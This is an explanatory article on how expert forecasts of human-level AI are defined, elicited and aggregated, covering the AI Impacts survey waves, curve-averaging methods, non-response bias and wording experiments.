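# Expert forecasts of human-level AI, and how surveys and closed meetings elicit them

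## Human-level AI, timelines and the people asked about them

Human-level AI is a general term for artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people at most or all of the tasks they do. Forecasts of its arrival go back at least to 1972, when the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 people working in or near the field when they expected a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The median answer was 2022, fifty years away. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a running list kept by the Berkeley research group AI Impacts and last updated in January 2024, includes twenty such surveys. Researchers now also collect forecasts from standing panels and at invitation-only meetings, and some individuals publish their own. People in the field call these forecasts timelines.

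### No agreed event

Two definitions recur more than most because AI Impacts has used them in four large surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines one of them, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore anything for which being human is itself the advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

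Full automation of labour is defined in terms of occupations instead of the tasks used to define HLMI. Under the survey's definition, an occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines "can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers", and full automation arrives when that holds for all occupations. The wording of the question makes this a matter of feasibility: for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people. Neither definition requires anyone to have built or deployed those machines, or to have lost a job.

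Respondents expect full automation of labour decades later than HLMI. In the December 2024 wave, the 50% year was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. In principle, though, the two events are close to identical, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. A world with HLMI should therefore already have full automation or be near it.

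Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more common term, but it has no standard meaning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, lists eight related concepts. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". Other writers require a system that can carry out all AI research by itself, or one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One proposal scores AI systems on tests adapted from human psychometrics, and GPT-5 scored 57%.

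Small differences in these definitions change which systems qualify. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts, defines AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote in the same post describes the event as beating "the top human performance", which is a different bar.) Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* requires only AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A machine that cannot install the wiring in a house, or that does the work at three times the price of a person, fails the test for HLMI but could pass both of these.

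Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI for all of them as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll is small, but its result fits what Sarma and colleagues conclude from the wider literature, that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different timelines.

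Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, perhaps inside one company, from its use in ordinary products and from measurable effects on the economy. Computer scientists usually forecast the existence of the capability, and economists its effects. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on employment until 2045 could therefore both be right. Astral Codex Ten's author gives a 50% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to do 90% of them.

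### What a timeline is

A careful timeline is a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by the end of that year. In symbols, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), where T is the unknown date of arrival. The curve never falls, but it may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks the event might never happen. The median year is the one in which the curve reaches 50%.

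Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who both say "50% by 2045":

| Chance of arrival by the end of | 2031 | 2036 | 2045 | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 35% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Ben | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 99% |

Both of them think the event is as likely to happen by the end of 2045 as it is to happen later or never. That doesn't mean they predict it will happen in 2045. If Ben gives a 46% chance that it happens by the end of 2044, he gives only a 4% chance that it happens during 2045.

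A headline that gave only Ana and Ben's shared median year would make them appear to agree and would leave out most of what a planner would want to know. Ana's probability of human-level AI by 2031 is ten times Ben's, but she also gives a 25% chance that it won't arrive this century, compared with Ben's 1%.

Real forecasts differ in width too. Astral Codex Ten's author puts 25% on AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so the middle half of his probability covers eighteen years. For the Forecasting Research Institute's experts the corresponding years are 2039, 2050 and 2065, but only on the condition that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 62.5%, which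 is in the late 2050s if one draws a straight line between the published points. This arithmetic is rough because it multiplies medians of separate answers, but it suggests that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the experts said.

Other conditions are easier to miss. The HLMI question assumes that science continues undisturbed, and some forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Several older surveys asked when human-level AI would come without mentioning probabilities, and AI Impacts finds it unclear how people understood the question. Their answers may or may not be the years by which they thought human-level AI was 50% likely.

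### Who counts as an expert

Survey organisers most often choose researchers who have published in leading AI venues. These researchers know the methods at first hand, including where they fail. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may know little about the non-technical forces that speed or slow a technology. AI Impacts also warns of possible bias, because people who think a project will succeed are more likely to join it, and people in general underestimate how long their own projects will take. If that's right, those who work most directly on human-level AI have the most relevant knowledge and also the strongest tendency to expect it too soon.

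Staff at the leading AI companies can see unreleased models and internal measurements. They are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts surveys, as Portfolio notes, because their employers publish less and less in the venues from which the surveys recruit. Events in November 2026 suggest that this matters. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, then moved their timelines sharply earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name the METR report as the biggest single reason. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, objected that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along, and that people should have adjusted months before. That may be true, but outsiders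 have reason to discount what a company reports about its own product.

That reason applies more strongly to executives, who know budgets and plans that nobody else knows but also have to raise money and recruit. At Davos in early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, projected that AI would handle most software engineering from end to end within six to twelve months, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September that the company's Astra model might open the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fall far short of the laboratory leaders' warnings. Readers cannot tell from this gap alone whether the leaders know more or have more to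 gain.

Safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could go wrong, have often thought longer about timelines than the people who build the systems. The AI Futures Project, for instance, models how automating AI research would feed back into the pace of progress. Selection bias is again a problem, however. AI Impacts points out that conference sessions on the effects of AGI are likely to attract people who think those effects are worth worrying about now, and careers in safety research presumably do the same.

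Unlike the other groups, forecasters have a measured record. Superforecasters are people with proven accuracy on short-range questions, whether or not they know the subject. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. They cite a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured discussion. The same caution applies to Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts. Its users' median for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that Sarma and colleagues consider easier to meet than many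 definitions of AGI.

### From belief to public claim

Several steps separate an expert's belief from the number a newspaper prints, and each can change that number. Organizers first choose whom to ask, and some of those people decline to answer. If those who reply differ from the group they are meant to represent, the result contains a selection effect. Organizers also word the question, and different wording can shift the answers even if beliefs stay the same, which is a framing effect.

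The terms on which people speak can also affect what they say. A researcher risks nothing by giving an odd answer on an anonymous form, while an executive on a stage has investors and regulators in the audience. Many closed meetings use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who was there. With a jointly signed paper, readers know every author's name but not what each would have written alone. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), for example, has 22 authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

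Someone then has to turn many answers into one. Grace and colleagues ask each person for three points, each pairing a year with a probability. They fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through each person's points and average the curves year by year:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The year in which this average reaches 50% can differ from the middle person's median year. Suppose three people have medians of 2030, 2040 and 2100, and put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 80%, 50% and 5%. The middle median is 2040, but the averaged curve has reached only 45% by then, so it reaches 50% later. Writers call both results "the median", so readers have to check which one a writer means.

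The average also combines each person's own uncertainty with disagreement between people. Murphy and colleagues found that each accounted for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts. A bigger sample makes the estimate of the average more precise but reduces neither the uncertainty nor the disagreement, so a narrow confidence band around a survey's curve does not show that experts agree.

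Even careful organisations make mistakes at the last step, reporting the results. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported that its panel gave a 23% chance of "rapid progress" in AI by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best match for reality. An expert can answer 23% to that and be almost certain that most colleagues will choose another scenario. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explains the mistake, and the institute has since corrected both its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. A reader commented in the question's favour that researchers often ask people about others' views because it eases the pressure to give an acceptable answer.

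Sarma and colleagues misstate the definition of HLMI when they discuss the AI Impacts results. They describe it as machines that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical human. That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it sets a much lower bar than the AI Impacts definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of their RAND text, and they did not catch the error when they checked it.

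The figures below concern different events, so they are not directly comparable. They are the most recent of their kind, except for an old conference poll.

| Kind of evidence | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of published researchers | 2042 | 50% year for HLMI, from answers of December 2024 (Portfolio) |
| Conference polls | 2074 | 50% year for human-level AI in a 2018 poll, the latest conference poll in AI Impacts' list |
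| Standing panels | 2050 | Median expert's 50% year for AGI, if it comes before 2100; April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) |
| Unattributed accounts of closed meetings | None comparable | Such an account may omit who spoke and how many agreed |
| Forecasts by named people | 35–65% | Chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028; November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) |
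| Agreed texts | 22 | Authors who put their names to one paper in September 2026 (Chan and colleagues) |

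## Surveys sent to published AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, under the name Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The method has hardly changed. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, and her co-authors collect the names of people who recently published at leading machine-learning venues, look up their email addresses and send them a link to an online questionnaire.

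Nobody answers every question in the survey. Software assigns most questions at random to part of the sample, which keeps the survey to about sixteen minutes but means that fewer people answer each question than the headline count suggests. Of the 2,778 people who took part in 2023, Grace and colleagues had usable answers about HLMI from 1,714 and about the full automation of labour from 774. Random assignment reduces precision but doesn't favour any opinion. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method, Grace writes that everyone who finished the survey saw two of four versions of the question on human extinction, and that all four drew similar answers.

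The questions about timing come in two versions. Half the respondents receive the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half receive three dates and estimate the probability for each. For HLMI the dates are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The other timing questions use 50 years instead of 40. The difference began as a mistake in an early wave, and the organisers have kept it so that the waves stay comparable. The published median year combines the answers from both halves.

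### Four waves

In 2016 the organisers wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 352 of them, or 21%, replied. The averaged forecast was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061.

The second wave ran from June to August 2022 with almost identical questions. The organisers contacted a random half of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021, because they were sharing the list with another survey team. Of those contacted, 738 (17%) replied and 536 finished the survey. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060. AI Impacts first reported the year as 2059, and press reports still use that figure. Grace and colleagues explain that later changes to the code and data cleaning moved it by a year.

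AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported that the expected wait for human-level AI was about eight years shorter than in 2016, having fallen from 45 years to 37. That is true but slightly misleading, because six years had passed between the surveys and the forecast date had moved only two years earlier. The post also acknowledges that its headline is biased, since it leaves out the answers about full automation of labour, which gave much later dates.

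For the third wave, in October 2023, the organisers added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They collected about 21,800 names and found addresses for 20,066. After 1,607 messages bounced or failed, 18,459 working addresses remained, and 15% of those people (2,778) replied. This time 95% of respondents finished the survey.

In a trial, the organisers offered one twentieth of the list $50, or the same sum to a charity, and offered another twentieth nothing. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone, including the group first offered nothing. The survey's forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

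The organisers ran the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio reports that they sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and received 2,052 replies (10%). They then removed people they had invited by mistake, nearly a quarter of those who replied, which left 1,580. The remaining answers produced the 2042 figure for HLMI. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the same page gives 2,778 respondents for the 2023 wave.

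| Wave | Venues whose authors received invitations | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (random half) | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | The same six | 1,580, after removals | 10% | 2042 |

The forecast year for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved by one year in the six years before the 2022 survey, then fell by thirteen years in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. The organisers added new venues in 2023, but that doesn't explain the drop. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the 2023 sample, gave a 50% year within about three months of everyone else's. Chance doesn't explain the drop either, at least among the half of respondents who filled in years. Grace and colleagues compared these respondents' answers after trimming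 the extremes, and found that the average 50% year had fallen by 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4).

The shift is still odd, because forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks included in both waves, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech in a noisy room, moved earlier by only one year on average. Eleven of the 32 moved later. If researchers had concluded that the whole field was progressing faster than they had thought, these forecasts should have moved more. The data fit two explanations. ChatGPT, which came out between the two waves, may have changed researchers' view of what would follow the narrow tasks. Or the mood of the year may affect answers about a distant, vaguely imagined event more than answers about a concrete task like folding laundry.

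Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance that area had covered in that time, then extrapolated linearly. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years from the direct question about HLMI. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because nobody knows what share of areas would have to reach human level before machines could do every task.

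### The people asked twice

A change between waves can mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers answered. The way to tell these apart is to go back to the same people. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, did this in late 2019, when they contacted respondents from the 2016 wave again as part of a new survey. Their forecasting results cover 296 researchers. (Grace and colleagues put the number who took part in the survey at 524, out of 2,652 invited.)

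The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues gave 2060 for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI. Among people who answered in both 2016 and 2019, the averaged forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

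So the repeat answers show very little stability, but they don't show real instability either. In such a small group, a shift of fourteen years could be noise, and a real change of several years could not have been detected. The averages stayed near 2060, but a large sample can produce nearly the same average twice even if many of its members would give a different answer the next time, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. It's therefore risky to read "2060" as a view that researchers had settled on and then gave up after ChatGPT.

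### From three answers to one curve

To calculate a 50% year such as 2047, the analysts first clean the answers. They discard those that make no sense as a forecast, mainly ones in which the probability of arrival falls over time. In 2023 they discarded 555 such answers from 206 people. If someone typed "2033" into a box meant for a number of years, the analysts read it as ten years. They count "never" as 100 million years.

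The gamma curve that they then fit to each person's three points has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ:

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) u^(k−1) e^(−u) du

Here t is the number of years from the survey, F(t) is the probability that HLMI has arrived by then, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The analysts can adjust only two numbers to match three points, so the curve generally passes close to the points but not through all of them. With k = 1 the gamma curve becomes exponential, which means that if HLMI has not arrived yet, its chance of arriving in the coming year is always the same. An exponential curve with a median of m years is F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m).

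Averaging the curves can put the 50% year in a surprising place. Suppose Carla answers 10% after 1.5 years, 50% after 10 and 90% after 33, while Dev's answers for the same probabilities are 15, 100 and 332 years. Exponential curves fit both of them almost exactly, with medians of 10 and 100 years. The averaged curve is

F(t) = 1 − ½ [2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100)]

and it reaches 50% when 2^(−t/10) + 2^(−t/100) = 1. That equation has no neat solution, but trial and error gives t ≈ 26.

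| Years from the survey | Carla | Dev | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| 26 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 55 | 98% | 32% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% | 75% |

Averaging the two medians would have given 55 years. The averaged curve has already reached 65% by then, because Carla is nearly certain that HLMI will have arrived and Dev gives it about one chance in three. The pooled median is much closer to the earlier median and depends only weakly on how late the other one is. If Dev's median were 1,000 years instead of 100, the pooled median would rise from 26 years to about 49, while the average of the two medians would rise from 55 to 505.

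A good reason to average curves instead of years is that a single "never", entered as 100 million years among 1,714 answers, would push a plain average of years past 58,000. In the averaged curve, the same answer only removes one person's contribution. Sceptics still affect the curve, because if a tenth of respondents said "never", the rest would have to average about 56% before the pooled curve reached 50%.

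The results depend partly on the choice of a gamma distribution. If Dev had been in the half of the sample that receives dates, he would have entered about 7%, 13% and 24% for 10, 20 and 40 years. None of those answers gives a year by which HLMI is more likely than not, so his median of 100 years would come entirely from the shape of the fitted curve. Someone who gave the same three answers but thought HLMI might well prove impossible would get the same median, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%.

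Other methods are defensible. AI Impacts (2024) has published a report by Tom Adamczewski on how to analyse these forecasts, and it now offers a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, with open-source code, alongside the original paper.

### The people who did not answer

About five in six of the researchers with working addresses did not respond to the 2023 survey, and nine in ten did not respond to the next one. Such rates are ordinary for long mailing lists. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggests a rate of roughly 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Selection can still bias the results, by an amount that depends on how far nonrespondents' views differ from those of respondents.

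A little arithmetic gives a sense of scale. If r is the response rate, R the average probability that respondents give for some year, and N the average that the others would have given, the average for everyone invited is

P = rR + (1 − r)N

Suppose respondents give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, as in the 2023 wave, and non-respondents would have said 40%. With a response rate of r = 0.15, the average for everyone surveyed is 41.5%, which is 8.5 points lower. The 2023 curve rises by 40 points between 2027 and 2047, or about two points a year, so the 50% year for the whole group would be roughly four years later, or more if the curve rises more slowly after 2047. A ten-point difference of opinion would therefore change the headline estimate without making it useless.

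The organisers tried to limit the difference between people who responded and people who didn't. They offered $50 to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. The invitations described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that recipients' opinions would be less likely to determine whether they took part. This precaution was less effective because the emails also linked to earlier waves and named some of the organisers with their affiliations, and by 2023 the series was well known.

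Grace and colleagues then used public records to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. The paper's abstract describes most groups as responding "at similar rates", which seems to understate these differences.

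Uneven reply rates distort the forecast only if the groups disagree about it. The only clear difference in timing was that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. They made up about 39% of those who gave a region. If the true share were 46%, as a reply rate of 84% implies, correcting for it would make the combined forecast less than a year earlier. This estimate treats people who work in Asia and people who studied there as the same group, although they don't fully overlap. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they make up only about a tenth of the field.

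Forecasts of HLMI did not differ significantly by citation count, so the missing senior researchers may not matter much. The comparison does not settle the question, because it splits respondents into four groups of 53 to 63 people, and with groups that small a real difference of several years could easily go unnoticed.

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought before the survey to when HLMI might arrive, and 10.3% to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. As Grace and colleagues argue, this is evidence that the sample was not full of people for whom the future of AI is an ideological cause. But they have no matching figure for non-respondents, so enthusiasts could still be over-represented. Skipped questions are a minor concern, since on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

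None of these checks cover researchers who were never on the list, such as company staff who no longer publish. Industry researchers who do publish are also less likely to reply. If company staff expect HLMI sooner than academics do, both gaps make the survey's median later than the median for the whole field. Sarma and colleagues also list the optimism of people who choose to work in AI as a bias of such surveys, and this makes the median earlier. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

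In the forum discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one critic of the 2023 wave raised selection bias, among other concerns, and doubted that the survey justified its cost. Another participant replied that the critic had not quantified the bias, and that even serious non-response interferes less with comparisons between questions, such as which tasks researchers expect AI to do sooner.

The reply is good, and it also applies to comparisons between waves. If the people who answer always expect HLMI five years earlier than those who don't, that error cancels out when one wave is compared with another. This makes the fall from 2060 to 2047 more trustworthy than either date. But this holds only if the same kinds of people keep answering, and the response rate has fallen in every wave, from 21% to 10%. The five-year move between 2023 and 2024 is small enough that a change in who replied could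 explain some of it.

### Opinion at one date

With those reservations, the surveys show how opinion was spread among researchers who published at a few leading venues in a particular year. The answers vary so widely that, as Grace and colleagues point out, only a few of them can be close to the truth. An average of many poor guesses can still be good if the errors cancel out. But AI researchers read the same papers and watch the same product launches, so they may well all be wrong in the same direction, and a larger sample would not correct that.

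Respondents may not realise how much they disagree with each other. When the organisers asked 671 of them how much their view of when high-level machine intelligence would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% chose "not much" and only 10% chose "a lot".

The date of the answers matters as much as their spread. The answers behind the 2042 figure were 21 months old when it was made public. The median had once moved by thirteen years in less time than that, and readers cannot tell from the fourth wave whether it has moved again since.

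The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more recent, and its respondents had also written or contributed to papers on AI. Summing the shares that Playtech reports shows that 66% of the 103 researchers thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. This result is not directly comparable with the forecast of 2042, because the poll used a lower bar than HLMI, counted preprints as well as peer-reviewed papers when selecting respondents, and offered ranges of years instead of asking for probabilities. Any of these differences could produce a gap between the two results even if no researcher had changed their mind since 2024.

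## Experiments on how the question is worded

The AI Impacts surveys contain two controlled experiments on wording. In both, software randomly assigns each researcher one version of a timing question. The groups come from the same mailing list and answer in the same few weeks, and the analysts process their answers in the same way. Because assignment is random, the groups should hold similar views on average, so a large difference between their forecasts has to come from the questions.

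In one experiment, some respondents forecast when machines will be able to do every task, and others forecast when machines will be able to do every occupation. In the other experiment, half the respondents answer with a number of years and the rest answer with a probability. Grace and colleagues have each person use the same form of answer throughout to avoid confusion, so they cannot tell whether any individual researcher would give contradictory answers in the two forms.

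### Every task or every occupation

Most respondents forecast HLMI, and a smaller random group forecasts the full automation of labour. Both questions ask about feasibility, not adoption, and tell people to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage. They differ as follows:

| | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | For any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers |
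| Assumption about science | It continues without major disruption | None |
| Questions just before | None about particular jobs | Four named occupations, then the respondent's own choice of a job likely to be among the last automated |
| Dates, for those who give probabilities | 10, 20 and 40 years ahead | 10, 20 and 50 years ahead |

The definitions are close, but the experiment changes more than the definition, which makes its result harder to interpret.

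Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the chance of full automation should, for every year t, be at least as high as the chance of HLMI:

F_occupations(t) ≥ F_tasks(t)

The answers run the other way. In 2023 the HLMI group gave a 50% chance by 2047. The occupations group gave 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, and a straight line between those points puts full automation at only about 15% by 2047. (The real curve probably rises faster at first, so the true figure may be a little higher.)

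| Wave | 50% year, HLMI | 50% year, full automation | Gap in years | Answers (HLMI / full automation) | Ratio of the two waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 259 / 97 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 461 / 202 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 1,714 / 774 | 3.9 |

The 2016 counts include answers that the analysts later discarded. Grace and colleagues also give the year 2136 for that wave in one passage, but the original paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), reports a wait of 122 years from 2016, which is 2138.

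In the December 2024 wave, the dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, a gap of 56 years. The gap has almost halved since 2022 as both dates have drawn nearer, but the wait for full automation is still about four times the wait for HLMI, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that researchers have become more consistent. The waits also differ by a large factor at lower probabilities. In 2023, the 10% years were only a decade apart, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation, but these were waits of four and 14 years.

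The gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation appears in more than one region. In 2016, respondents who took their first degree in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and full automation 104 years away. Those who took theirs in North America put them 74 and 169 years away.

The gap also appears when people consider single occupations. In 2023 the forecasts for surgeon and AI researcher were both later than the forecast for HLMI, although HLMI should include everything that surgeons and AI researchers do. Similarly, respondents put the narrow task of solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics 27 years away, three years after their forecast for HLMI, when machines could supposedly do every task. That comparison hints that the early date for HLMI needs explaining as much as the late date for full automation.

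### Why the two dates differ

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. In the preprint of the 2023 results, they list several possible causes. None has clear support, although the surveys contain some evidence about most of them.

Perhaps people asked about occupations think of adoption. In ordinary speech, automating a job means replacing the person who does it, which requires willing employers and perhaps a change in the law. Respondents may keep to that meaning even when told to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their RAND review, writing that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", when the definition requires only that machines could be built. If the mistake can get through a research organisation's checks, someone filling in a sixteen-minute questionnaire could easily make it too.

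The forecasts for single occupations count against this explanation. Licensing, liability and nervous patients would all delay the adoption of robot surgeons, while an AI company could automate its own research as soon as it had the means. If respondents were thinking mainly of adoption, one would expect them to give a later date for surgeons than for AI researchers, but they did the opposite. This evidence is weak, because respondents may think that AI research is much harder to automate. A better test would ask the occupations group for two dates, one when machines could do every job and one when they actually would. If the first date were close to the HLMI date, confusion with adoption would explain most of the gap.

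Respondents may also think of physical work when they read about occupations and of work on a screen when they read about tasks. But when the 2023 respondents named a job likely to be among the last automated, the most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56) and management (49). These answers suggest that respondents did not see manual work as the main obstacle. The organisers could test this by specifying in both questions that physical work counts and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

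Only the HLMI question includes the instruction to assume undisturbed science, so people in the occupations group may have allowed for a war or another disaster that stops research. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose both groups expect the same progress if nothing goes wrong, and a disruption would prevent full automation altogether. To bring a 50% chance by 2047 down to 15%, the occupations group would have to think a disruption was about 70% likely. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but the average one probably isn't. The organisers could easily test this by adding the instruction to half of the occupations questions.

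The order of the questions is harder to dismiss as an explanation. People in the occupations group have just considered four jobs and tried to name one of the hardest to automate, so obstacles are fresh in their minds. The HLMI group does neither. Searching for a difficult job can't fully explain the gap, because respondents give their late date for AI researchers before they are asked to do it. But thinking about any concrete job might be enough to make people more cautious. Asking half the occupations group about full automation first would show how much the order contributes.

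Finally, many respondents may have no settled forecast for either version of the question to reveal. They may work out an answer when they see the question, and its wording may affect what they think of first. "Every task" might make them think of the recent pace of AI research, while "every occupation" might make them think of how slowly workplaces change.

To distinguish unsettled opinion from a difference in interpretation, the organisers would have to ask the same people both questions, perhaps some weeks apart and in random order, and then show them their answers. People who regard the events as different would probably defend the gap between their dates and explain what machines would still be unable to do in the years between. People without a settled forecast would probably revise one or both dates. The organisers could also compare respondents who have thought a lot about the subject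 with those who have not. If the gap is much smaller in the first group, unsettled opinion is a good explanation for the extra gap in the second.

### Years or probabilities

The second experiment is cleaner, because both groups forecast the same event under the same definition and assumptions. Grace and colleagues call the version that asks for years the fixed-probabilities framing, and the version that asks for probabilities the fixed-years framing. If a researcher's beliefs form a curve F, the two versions ask for different points on it:

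- fixed probabilities: F⁻¹(0.1), F⁻¹(0.5) and F⁻¹(0.9)
- fixed years, for HLMI: F(10), F(20) and F(40)

Someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening within 20 years should answer "20 years" to the middle question in the first version and "50%" to the middle question in the second. If people are assigned to the two versions at random, the averaged curves should therefore be almost the same.

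In 2023 the two wordings produced very different forecasts. The 875 people who received fixed probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, or by 2040. The 837 who received fixed years did not reach 50% until 2057, which was 34 years away, twice as long. The combined figure is 2047.

Fixed years also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports an effect in every prediction question of the first wave and in the pilot studies before it. Its regression, which adjusts for gender, citations, seniority and region, gives a coefficient of −0.34 on the logarithm of the median forecast wait for people given fixed probabilities. Since e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71, their typical forecast wait was about 29% shorter. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the estimate is imprecise (p = 0.044) and its standard error is consistent with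 a reduction of anywhere from about 1% to almost half.

Some of the difference may come from the analysis. When someone who is given dates answers with only low probabilities, as the invented sceptic Dev would have done, the 50% year comes from the fitted gamma curve, whereas people in the other version name that year themselves. An analyst could check this without a new survey, because the anonymised answers from 2023 are public. They could take the fitted curves of people who named years, read off the probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years, fit new curves to those, and see how far the medians move.

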